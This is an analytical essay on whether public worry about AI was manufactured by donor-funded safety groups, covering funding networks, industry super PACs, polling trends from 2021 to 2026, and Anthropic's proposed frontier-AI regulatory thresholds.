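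Research and criticism can overlap. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, with a $36 million grant. Most of Redwood's work is technical, but its findings about a breach can alarm the public more than any advertisement. A sceptic may fairly ask whether a group with this funder would ever report that there was little to worry about. Outsiders can answer that by checking its work rather than guessing at its motives.

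The donors also have a financial interest in Anthropic, the company at the centre of the dispute. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in it, as Thayer pointed out, and FTX put in $500 million before going bankrupt. In Ough's account of the investors' side, they wanted to help steer a company that promised to be more careful than OpenAI. The investments matter to the funding claim because the same few fortunes support both an AI company and many of the groups that are supposed to watch over it.

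That connection may soon become much stronger. Stan writes that as much as $40 billion a year in further giving depends on two stock market listings by AI companies. If it arrives, one year's donations could be forty times Weiss-Blatt's total so far. Charities expecting that money would also have a reason to want the listings to go well, and Coxon's posts were unlikely to help with that.

Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and that it wanted the benefits of AI too. Any large donor would say this, and it doesn't address how far one funder can shape a field. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave a more useful answer when he called the movement "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest. Many of the entities on her map are university laboratories and blogs, and their use of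 similar language doesn't show that they take instructions.

Weiss-Blatt replies that the ecosystem is not a grassroots movement but "a top down one". She has a point about the money. A field with one dominant donor will tend to study what the donor finds interesting, and people who want grants will learn to describe their work in terms the donor favors, even if no one tells them to. This makes the field less independent than it looks from a list of hundreds of names, and it is a good reason for other donors to pay for some of the research. But Sacks alleged a campaign, and proving that would require evidence that the funder told grantees what to say or when to say it.

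Liberals as well as conservatives have voiced this sort of suspicion. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* asked much the same question but directed suspicion at the AI industry.

### The money on the other side

The AI industry also pays to influence opinion and has spent heavily on elections. It mainly uses super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The biggest, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours light national rules over state laws.

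Anthropic, by contrast, announced a $20 million gift in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, lead the group.

| Recipient or spender | Known backers | Sum | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and others | $125 million | What the group said it raised in 2025 |
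| Innovation Council Action | Allies of Trump's AI policy | At least $100 million | Spending it announced for the midterms |
| Meta's political committees | Meta | $65 million | Planned spending on state elections, as the New York Times reported in February 2026 |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, among others | $20 million | Anthropic's February 2026 gift alone |

These sums are of different kinds, and a group that announces $100 million has not necessarily spent it. They also date from before the height of the campaign. A total would be falsely precise, but the industry's committees clearly started with several times as much election money as Anthropic had given. Critics of the industry were catching up by the autumn. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported in mid-October that donors concerned with safety were giving large sums to campaigns.

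These figures are not directly comparable to Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion, because her total covers many years and includes much laboratory research, while the committees were raising money to win elections in a single cycle. The side Sacks supports announced the larger budget for political spending, but the safety donors probably gave more to research and advocacy over the past decade.

Johnston investigated whether the people alleging a coordinated campaign were part of one themselves. He runs the Midas Project, a group that criticises the conduct of AI companies, so he isn't neutral either. He used AI tools to help collect more than 10,000 posts from X, identify dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety advocates, and sort their posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult", some tied AI safety to the "woke left", and others attacked METR, the evaluation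 group that Benton was joining. All nine lines of attack had been in use for some time, and posts using each of them increased sharply immediately after Coxon resigned.

Many of the busiest accounts belonged to people connected to Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz or the White House. Johnston also includes *All-In*, Sacks's podcast, which he says has ties to the White House and Innovation Council Action. He concludes that the accusation of a concerted campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

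Johnston's evidence is better organised than Thayer's but has the same weakness. People angry about the biggest AI story of the year could be expected to post a sudden burst of hostile messages without any coordination, just as safety advocates could be expected to share Coxon's posts. Johnston searched for accounts that made these attacks, so his collection can identify loud critics but cannot show how they compare with everyone else. He suspects that somebody planted some tabloid stories but does not show who. He also acknowledges that several prolific critics had no known link to the industry, including a few on the left who think the fear of AI is industry hype.

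He is more persuasive about shared interests. Several of the organisations in his account have money at stake in AI policy, and one of them, Andreessen Horowitz, helps fund the political groups that were posting alongside it. If sharing a donor makes AI safety groups part of an "op", then these political groups are part of one too.

### Sacks's own investments

In November 2025 the New York Times reported that Sacks had kept 708 technology investments after taking his government post, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI that his policies could help. Many were small stakes held through funds. He had sold or begun selling many of the holdings most likely to cause a conflict of interest, and the White House had then given him ethics waivers, which let an official work on matters that affect his own finances.

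Sacks dismissed the report as a "nothing burger" and said the newspaper had spent months on accusations that his side had refuted. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest and said he had followed the rules for special government employees. His lawyers complained to the newspaper in writing.

The waiver made Sacks's arrangement lawful, but someone who owns parts of hundreds of AI-related companies still has reason to prefer light regulation. He might well have held the same opinions with no money in the industry, as plenty of people do. His critics can't infer his motives from his portfolio, just as he can't infer Moskovitz's from a stake in Anthropic. But unlike Moskovitz, Sacks was helping to make government policy, and the public has a stronger claim to know what a presidential adviser owns than what a private donor owns.

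### Advocacy and astroturfing

Astroturfing means making a paid or centrally run campaign look like a grassroots movement. Ordinary advocates, including environmental charities, gun owners and sugar makers, also raise money, hire publicists, agree on a message and time their announcements. The difference is whether a campaign hides its sponsor, whether one organiser secretly directs people who seem independent, and whether the supporters are who they claim to be.

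No one has produced evidence about AI's critics comparable to what investigators found about the 2017 fight over internet regulation. Officials in New York found that broadband companies had paid for a campaign that sent the government more than eight million comments in the names of people who had never agreed to them. The investigators had subpoenas and could follow the contracts from the companies to the firms that made up the comments.

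False identity is the easiest part to rule out for Coxon. He is a real researcher who worked at both companies, and Stanciuc reported that Anthropic's head of alignment science backed him under his own name. The employees who had called for slower development in July also signed publicly. The wider movement's donors are mostly known. Coefficient Giving publishes its grants, which is partly why outsiders such as Weiss-Blatt can trace them.

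The critics look weakest on disclosure. If an AI safety organisation paid DEY. to promote Coxon while he denied outside help, the sponsorship was concealed, and it would be fair to call that publicity "astroturfing". The word would still not apply to the 1,100 employees or to a farmer who objects to a data centre. So far, Pirate Wires has reported the relationship citing unnamed sources, and the payer is unknown.

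The industry's side also has a mixed record on disclosure. Leading the Future is a super PAC, so it must name its donors to the Federal Election Commission, and voters can look them up. Johnston also lists Alliance for the Future, which he calls a "dark-money group", meaning it does not have to reveal its donors. The offers of $5,000 to influencers for videos about China came on behalf of Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future. A video made under such a deal looks like one person's opinion. If the influencer doesn't tell viewers who paid for it, the video is closer to astroturfing than anything yet documented about Coxon, because the payment and the client are both known in the influencer deals.

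### The statement against Anthropic

If one organiser were directing the criticism, the critics should at least not work against each other. On 18 November 2026, two months after Sacks spoke on Fox, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signatories accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected that in February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

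The Center for AI Safety is a prominent part of the network that Sacks describes, and Open Philanthropy has given it millions of dollars. Max Tegmark, who signed, leads the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn helped to found. Moskovitz and Tallinn had both invested in the company, yet people whose organisations have depended on them publicly attacked it shortly before it was due to sell shares. Someone directing the whole campaign would have had no obvious reason to want that.

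Other signatures are hard to explain by funding or ideology. One signatory, the psychologist Steven Pinker, has argued for years that fears of an AI apocalypse are overblown. Some signatories were accelerationists, who presumably dislike Anthropic for its warnings. They and the safety researchers could agree that the company's conduct does not match its words, even if they disagree about almost everything else.

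The centre organised the statement, and it came at a damaging moment. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised Musk's AI company, which competes with Anthropic. Anyone who found Coxon's timing suspicious should find this suspicious too. But the centre and the signatories all put their names to the statement.

Like Coxon's resignation, the statement is hard to reconcile with Sacks's October 2025 theory that Anthropic itself was behind the fear. A defender of the theory could answer that the attack was part of the plan, meant to make the movement look independent, but no evidence could count against the theory if both praise for Anthropic and attacks on it were taken as signs of its control.

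Sacks's November 2025 theory, about a network of donors, holds up better. Rich people who sincerely fear AI might fund groups that criticise every company, including one they own shares in, and might accept the financial loss. Together, Weiss-Blatt's map and Adelstein's reply describe roughly this kind of movement, with a few large donors and frequent quarrels.

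## Did a campaign create the public's worry about AI?

Most of the growth in Americans' worry about AI came in one burst in 2023, three years before Sacks spoke on Fox, so it is hard to blame on Coxon or the headlines of September 2026. The timing is weaker evidence against the theory Sacks put forward in November 2025. Roytburg reported him arguing then that "propaganda money" from a few donors had reshaped the American debate. Groups that those donors support first got worldwide press attention in 2023 as well.

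### When the worry rose

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, has asked Americans much the same question every year since 2021: whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results for every year. The latest survey covered 3,488 adults and ran from 22 to 28 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

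| Year | All adults, more concerned | All adults, more excited | Under 30, more concerned | Aged 50 to 64, more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Pew's wording has changed a little. In 2021, it began with a short definition and wrote "artificial intelligence computer programs" (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). Such a small change is unlikely to explain the 14-point rise between 2022 and 2023.

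Two bigger things happened between those surveys. Pew did the 2022 survey in December, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the following summer, tens of millions of people had tried a chatbot, and teachers were marking essays that chatbots had written. In the same months, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, and the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Both organisations belong to the network Sacks describes. The dates are the best support for Sacks in any of these polls, but we can't tell from them how much of the rise came from the warnings and how much from chatbots themselves.

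After 2023, the Pew figures fit Sacks's theory badly. Concern stayed between 50 and 52 per cent for three years while the donors kept giving and the political groups on both sides began to spend. If money had produced the worry, concern should have risen as spending grew. A campaign could have kept concern from falling as people got used to chatbots, but nothing in the figures suggests that it did.

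Some polls show flat levels of concern about AI, but Fox News found that the share of registered voters who were concerned rose from 56 per cent in 2023 to 63 per cent and then 66 per cent. The biggest increases were among women, voters without a college degree, Democrats and liberals.

Pew's total stayed steady because changes in two age groups cancelled out. Adults under 30 became much more worried after 2024, while people aged 50 to 64 became less worried. The rise among under-30s could reflect a social media campaign, which might reach young people first, or concern about jobs. Many of them are looking for their first job, and the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent in two years.

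### The fear of extinction

If AI safety groups changed public opinion, the change should be easiest to see in answers about extinction, which is their subject. Many people already said they were worried before either of the 2023 statements appeared. In a Monmouth University telephone poll of 805 people from January 2023, listed by the research group AI Impacts, 55 per cent were worried about AI as an existential threat.

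In April 2023, days after the open letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Forty-six per cent were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question in November, 43 per cent were. The widely reported extinction statement came out between the two polls. By the end of 2024, the figure was 36 per cent in a survey of 1,110 adults with almost identical wording (MarketingProfs, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*). The April result may already include some effect of the open letter, so it is not a clean baseline. Still, fear of extinction seems to have declined in the year and a half after the extinction statement.

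British results from 2023 give Sacks's claim more support. YouGov (2023), which had been asking the question for six years, recorded a sudden ten-point increase in the share of people who named AI as a top threat to human survival. YouGov linked the increase to the experts' warnings but also mentioned the arrival of ChatGPT. The question was about which threats are greatest, so a person could move AI up the list without becoming more frightened overall.

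In the United States the fear has since grown again among liberals but not conservatives. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals and went from 45 to 44 per cent among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

Pew's more general question has a similar split, though Republicans used to be the more worried party. According to Pew Research Center (2025), the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 in 2023 and 51 in 2025, while the Republican share fell nine points after 2023. Roser puts the 2026 figures at 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans.

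Warnings from safety groups might explain why liberals became more afraid, if liberals heard them more often or trusted them more. But voters also tend to take cues from their own party's leaders and react against the other party's. Trump returned to office in 2025 with the heads of the technology companies beside him and made AI a national priority. That would be enough to make some Democrats suspicious of AI and some Republicans friendlier to it. If so, politicians, including Trump, shaped opinion about AI.

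Telling a pollster that one fears for humanity also requires no commitment. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. In that poll, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. A campaign to frighten the public would presumably have tried to make AI a priority for more voters than that. YouGov has also asked about technology in general, and 41 per cent of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race.

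### Before and after September 2026

Quinnipiac University asked Americans the same question in March 2026 and again in late September. In March, 55 per cent of 1,397 adults reached by telephone expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, put the share at 53 per cent. The attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown all came between the two polls, but made no visible difference to the result.

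The share of people who think AI is moving too fast hardly changed either. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63 per cent. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 adults a similar question between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought development too fast, 8 per cent thought it too slow and about a quarter thought the pace right. The two results are less similar than these figures suggest, because 16 per cent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. Without them, Pew's figure would be 75 per cent, so the two polls do not show that alarm increased.

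One pollster did find an increase. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a survey from 18 to 21 September in which 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov recruits volunteers, whereas Quinnipiac, Pew and NORC contact people at random, which usually gives a more representative sample. But a pollster that uses the same kind of panel throughout can still detect a real change. The September warnings may have made people who were already worried see the dangers as more serious, without making many new people worried.

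The most quoted number from those weeks comes from a Quinnipiac poll, in which 73 per cent of Americans were very concerned (38 per cent) or somewhat concerned (35 per cent) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Quinnipiac asked this when the subject was getting heavy news coverage, and "could potentially" is easy to agree with, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people expect a catastrophe. A single poll also can't show whether what happened in September raised the fear.

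Roser's comparison is more useful for judging the general mood. He compared five random-sample surveys, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos, and in every one more Americans were negative about AI than positive. The size of the gap depends heavily on whether people could choose a middle answer. Four of the surveys were finished by the end of July. Only the Ipsos survey, of 2,545 adults in October, came after Coxon's resignation. In it, 17 per cent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 per cent called it "extremely good".

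### What people say they are worried about

Roytburg also quotes Adelstein as replying to Sacks that most people's fears about AI "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". He named cheating, bias and job loss instead. He is right about jobs. McClain and Park report that 71 per cent of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next twenty years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Quinnipiac University (2026) recorded a faster rise, from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. Fewer people fear for their own work. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026, 41 per cent of people with jobs were worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI.

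But Adelstein made that remark in November 2025, and more people now share the safety groups' main concern than it suggests. In the poll for the Associated Press, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly as many said the same about protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on both, but more Democrats (76 per cent) than Republicans (54 per cent) said AI was developing too fast.

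People mix these fears together. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who worried most that self-driving trucks would take his job. He also brought up *The Terminator*, a 1984 film about killer robots. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah who uses AI to prepare her lessons, worried most about its effects on children. When Quinnipiac asked people which of two dangers concerned them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. Safety groups warn about both, but Coxon and Benton mostly talked about the second.

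Opposition to data centres has even less to do with the extinction debate. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* gives opponents' reasons, with 72 per cent citing electricity costs and 64 per cent citing water use. Opposition is lower when people can choose to be neutral. In the Annenberg survey, which offered that choice, 49 per cent were opposed, 21 per cent in favour and 30 per cent neutral.

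In a Politico poll, 37 per cent of respondents supported a data centre and 28 per cent opposed it before any price was mentioned. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that support fell to 23 per cent if the data centre would add $5 to the monthly energy bill, and to 12 per cent if it would add $50. People who withdrew their support over $5 a month were probably not motivated by fear of superintelligence.

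Voters acted on these opinions on 3 November 2026, when 41 local measures to restrict data centres were on the ballot in ten states, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centres on nearly every measure, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B, a news site for Black Americans, reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) that the industry's only win came in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained of utility bills, water use and air pollution.

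A vote is better evidence than a poll answer because it has consequences. But these votes don't represent the whole country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where people are already angry about a particular project. Organisers must also have worked hard in many of these towns, as they do in any local election. To connect their work with the network Sacks alleges, someone would have to find that network's money or staff in the local campaigns. Even then, the network would have been campaigning about water and electricity.

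### Why are people in China more optimistic?

As evidence that the public mood was manufactured, Sacks pointed out that 83 per cent of people in China saw more benefit than harm in AI, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. He used the same figures at Davos in January 2026, and Bove reported that he took them from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) explains that such figures come from an annual survey by the polling company Ipsos.

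The gap between Chinese and American optimism about AI is older than the campaign that supposedly caused it. Stanford's 2023 AI Index reported an Ipsos survey from before ChatGPT in which 78 per cent of Chinese respondents and 35 per cent of Americans thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. That gap was 43 points, and in Sacks's figures it is 44. American optimism rose slightly in the years when propaganda was supposedly destroying it. Donors were already funding AI safety work before the first survey, so it doesn't show what Americans would have thought without that funding, but the public warnings of 2023 came later and the gap barely changed.

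Worry about AI in other countries also counts against Sacks's claim. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* finds that people in Canada, Australia and Britain are similarly nervous. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, finds that people in Asia and Latin America are more excited on average and more likely to see benefits. According to Gault's *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026), Gallup noticed that people in wealthy countries where daily AI use is common tend to be more fearful about the future, and called this the "Paradox of the Worried West". A campaign aimed at the American debate would not produce that pattern. Americans are, however, the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse.

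Chinese optimism has simpler explanations. Many people in China have watched their incomes rise alongside new technology for most of their lives. Their government promotes AI and controls the press, so they read less criticism of it, and some may prefer not to criticise a national project to a stranger. Ipsos also warns that its Chinese respondents, whom it surveys online, are more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole. If official enthusiasm can raise the Chinese figure, Sacks's comparison might reflect propaganda in favour of AI.

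### What could show that a campaign worked?

Trends can rule out some explanations, but they can't establish what made people worry. An experiment can provide better evidence. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms to society, or its benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it. They remained worried about the immediate harms, which respondents found much more troubling than catastrophe.

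So Sacks is right that warnings can increase fear. But such an experiment doesn't show how long the increase lasts, because participants read what the researchers give them and answer questions soon afterwards. Outside the experiment, people skip most headlines and hear replies to the rest. They may also distrust whoever gives the warning. In September, only 24 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies.

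Research on election advertising suggests that paid persuasion usually has little effect. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) combined 59 experiments with about 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, an advertisement moved viewers' opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Advertising may have more effect on subjects people know less about, such as AI in early 2023. Even so, a 14-point nationwide rise in worry in eight months would be an extraordinary result for a publicity campaign.

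Researchers could test directly whether a campaign raises worry about AI by choosing television markets at random, running a safety group's advertisements in some of them, and interviewing the same people in all of them for several months. It is too late to do that for 2023, but Pew draws its samples from a standing panel, so some of the same people probably answered both before and after the jump. Sacks would have a much stronger case if worry had risen mainly among those who had heard of the open letters, and hardly at all among those who had only tried ChatGPT.

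## Are the AI companies' warnings a bid for regulation that favours them?

Anthropic's published proposals would put nearly all of their costs on Anthropic and a few other very large companies. This counts against Sacks's claim that the company frightens people to get rules that only it can easily follow. A bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress gives his suspicion more support, though mainly because critics found it too lenient on Anthropic.

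Sacks's theory addresses the puzzle of why a company would tell the public that its own product is dangerous. Economists have a standard explanation for why businesses ask for regulation.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually get the regulation they want. A government can do things for a company that it cannot do for itself, such as pay subsidies, support prices, keep out new competitors and hold back substitutes, as butter producers wanted it to do with margarine. Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, so his theory alone does not prove that any particular rule favours the industry.

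A rule can help a company even if it costs the company money. Suppose a safety audit costs every company $10 million. A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue would hardly notice, but a start-up with $30 million in revenue would lose a third of it. The large company might gladly pay for its own audit if the same rule drove the start-up out of business.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for federal regulators, explained how such rules win support in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Some places in the American South banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the ban for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported it because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality.

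The Baptists in Yandle's story believe what they preach, regardless of who else profits from it. Amodei may likewise be sincere in supporting a rule that would benefit Anthropic, but the rule may still be a bad one. Anthropic is unusual in that it could be both Baptist and bootlegger, since many of its staff fear AI and its shareholders could benefit from rules that hurt competitors. The people involved may not know which motive matters more, because it is easy to believe in a rule that helps you.

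Yandle's account is a reason to read the details of Anthropic's proposals. Bootleggers benefited from a ban on Sunday alcohol sales but would have been ruined by a crackdown on Sunday drinking. If Anthropic wanted regulation that favoured it, its proposals should cost Anthropic little and smaller rivals a lot. They might also shield it from lawsuits, override stricter state laws, or restrict open-source (also called open-weight) models.

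### The "DMV for AI"

Sacks and Amodei argued about this in August 2026, a month before the dispute over Coxon. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, describes how it began. Gavin Baker, an investor, said on *All-In* that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sacks called this "hubristic" and repeated his charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic's head of communications called Baker's story "complete and utter nonsense", though Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not addressed it himself. Baker's account is hearsay, and the argument for regulatory capture is stronger without it.

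Amodei answered the broader charge in a post on X. He wrote that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as capture, while people elsewhere see it as a limit on corporate power. He considered both views too simple because so much depends on what the rules contain. He said Anthropic had tried "very hard" to propose rules that would slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or applied only to the most advanced models.

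He also expected AI to concentrate economic power without help from regulators, because training and running strong models takes so much computing power. He wrote that open-weight models would only partly solve this, since people still need computers to run them. He wanted rules that allowed such models but dealt with their particular risks.

Sacks replied that any regulatory agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office that issues driving licences and is known for long waits. He predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and a disadvantage against China, which would not accept the same constraints. Sacks said that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to hand out widely, while Sacks's side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

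Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, sided with Amodei. He repeated a joke by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, and added that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He conceded that big chains probably cope with the rules more easily, but thought the public was better off with food inspectors. He also noted that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars, as the DMV does.

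AI companies are not much like restaurants, since a new frontier model can need more than a billion dollars' worth of computing, far more than it takes to open a restaurant. But Kahn's concession about the chains still applies, because rules can favour big companies a little and be worth having. Someone who proves that Anthropic would gain from a safety law has found one drawback, which still has to be weighed against the harm the law prevents. On China, Kahn answered that the country already has stricter rules than America on labelling AI-generated content. Such rules do little to slow the training of frontier models, so Sacks's point about speed needs a better reply.

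Sacks also wrote as though the United States had no licensing to begin with. In June the government had temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. When it lifted the controls, Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) described the country as still operating "essentially a licensing regime" for frontier models. A company that has faced such restrictions has an ordinary business reason to want published rules and a right of appeal, even if they do nothing to hurt its rivals.

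### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

On 10 June 2026, Amodei argued for binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. He wanted outside experts to test the strongest models and the government to be able to block or reverse a release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that this went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and correctly predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

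On the same day, Anthropic (2026) published the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The framework places duties only on developers that develop models taking more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. FLOP are floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a computer.

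The duties concern four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that makes the other three worse. Anthropic describes this as a national system, and would support Congress overriding state laws only if the federal law were at least as strict as the framework's strongest measures. Even then, the federal law would override state laws only on a few specific functions, such as testing models for catastrophic risk, and states would keep control of everything else.

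OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, criticised OpenAI's proposal in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) for specifying how federal action would override state laws (pre-emption) far more fully than the thresholds, the methods of measurement or the institutions that would assess the models. Most of what the system needed to work did not exist yet, and policymakers would have to build much of it.

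If Congress passed such a law in that order, the companies would escape state rules before the federal ones were working. That would also be a kind of capture, though not the kind Sacks describes. Stigler's theory covers any policy an industry obtains for its own benefit, including relief from rules. It applies equally to the campaign against state laws by Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC.

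### A start-up and a frontier company under the same rules

A start-up that earned $30 million a year, spent $80 million on research and trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would meet the computing test but neither of the alternatives in the money test. It would therefore be exempt from Anthropic's June framework and would not need to publish a safety plan, hire an evaluator or report an incident. Ordinary law would still apply, and anyone its model injured could sue.

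A frontier company would have to write and publish a safety framework, name the executive responsible for it, and certify every year that it was following the framework. Within six months of the law's passage, it would have to start engaging an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company, and give the evaluator its best models and its unredacted reports. The evaluator could publish criticism without the company's permission.

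The company would publish a report on all four dangers every six months, and each significantly stronger model would need a document describing its tests and weaknesses. The company would have to report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days. It would also have to protect its models from theft, hire people to try to break in, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. Penalties would rise with repeated violations and with global revenue. In the worst case, the government could stop the company from releasing more models or make it restrict one already in use.

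The table compares how the June thresholds and a rule based only on computing power would apply to this start-up and some other invented companies.

| Company | Training compute (FLOP) | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Covered in June framework? | Covered by compute alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small start-up | 2 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | $80 million | No | Yes |
| The same start-up after it succeeds | 2 × 10²⁵ | $600 million | $300 million | Yes | Yes |
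| Rich laboratory with nothing to sell yet | 10²⁶ | None | $1.5 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Large software company with small models | 10²⁴ | $5 billion | $2 billion | No | No |
| Frontier company | 10²⁷ | $50 billion | $20 billion | Yes | Yes |

Sacks's most detailed objection concerns the computing test. On 17 October he wrote on X about a new bill, written by Anthropic, that was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of the post. Sacks allowed that parts of the bill might make sense if they applied only to "true frontier companies", but he thought the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". This complaint is much narrower than the one about the DMV in August, when he objected to having an agency at all.

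Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei published a second essay on slowing down. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that the leading models now take about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, so the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ is a hundred times lower. The rules would reach developers of much less capable systems, and established companies could absorb the cost more easily than small firms or independent developers.

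Sacks is right that 10²⁵ operations is no longer a large amount of computing. An Nvidia H100 chip manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10²⁵ would take about seven million chip-hours. At a rent of $2 an hour, that is around $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. At the same rate, 10²⁷ would cost around $1.4 billion. Anthropic has also lowered the threshold it supports. When it endorsed California's safety law in 2025, it called that law's threshold of 10²⁶ "an acceptable starting point", though it worried that some powerful models might not be covered.

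But the money test in the June framework protects small companies, and Anthropic has made that test more generous. In 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* gave $100 million as an example of a revenue cutoff, and the company asked start-ups for their views. A year later the figure was $500 million. Sacks's objection would defeat a rule based on computing power alone. If the October bill kept the June money test, it exempted the small firms he was worried about. Otherwise, he had found a serious flaw, and Amodei had broken his word about smaller competitors.

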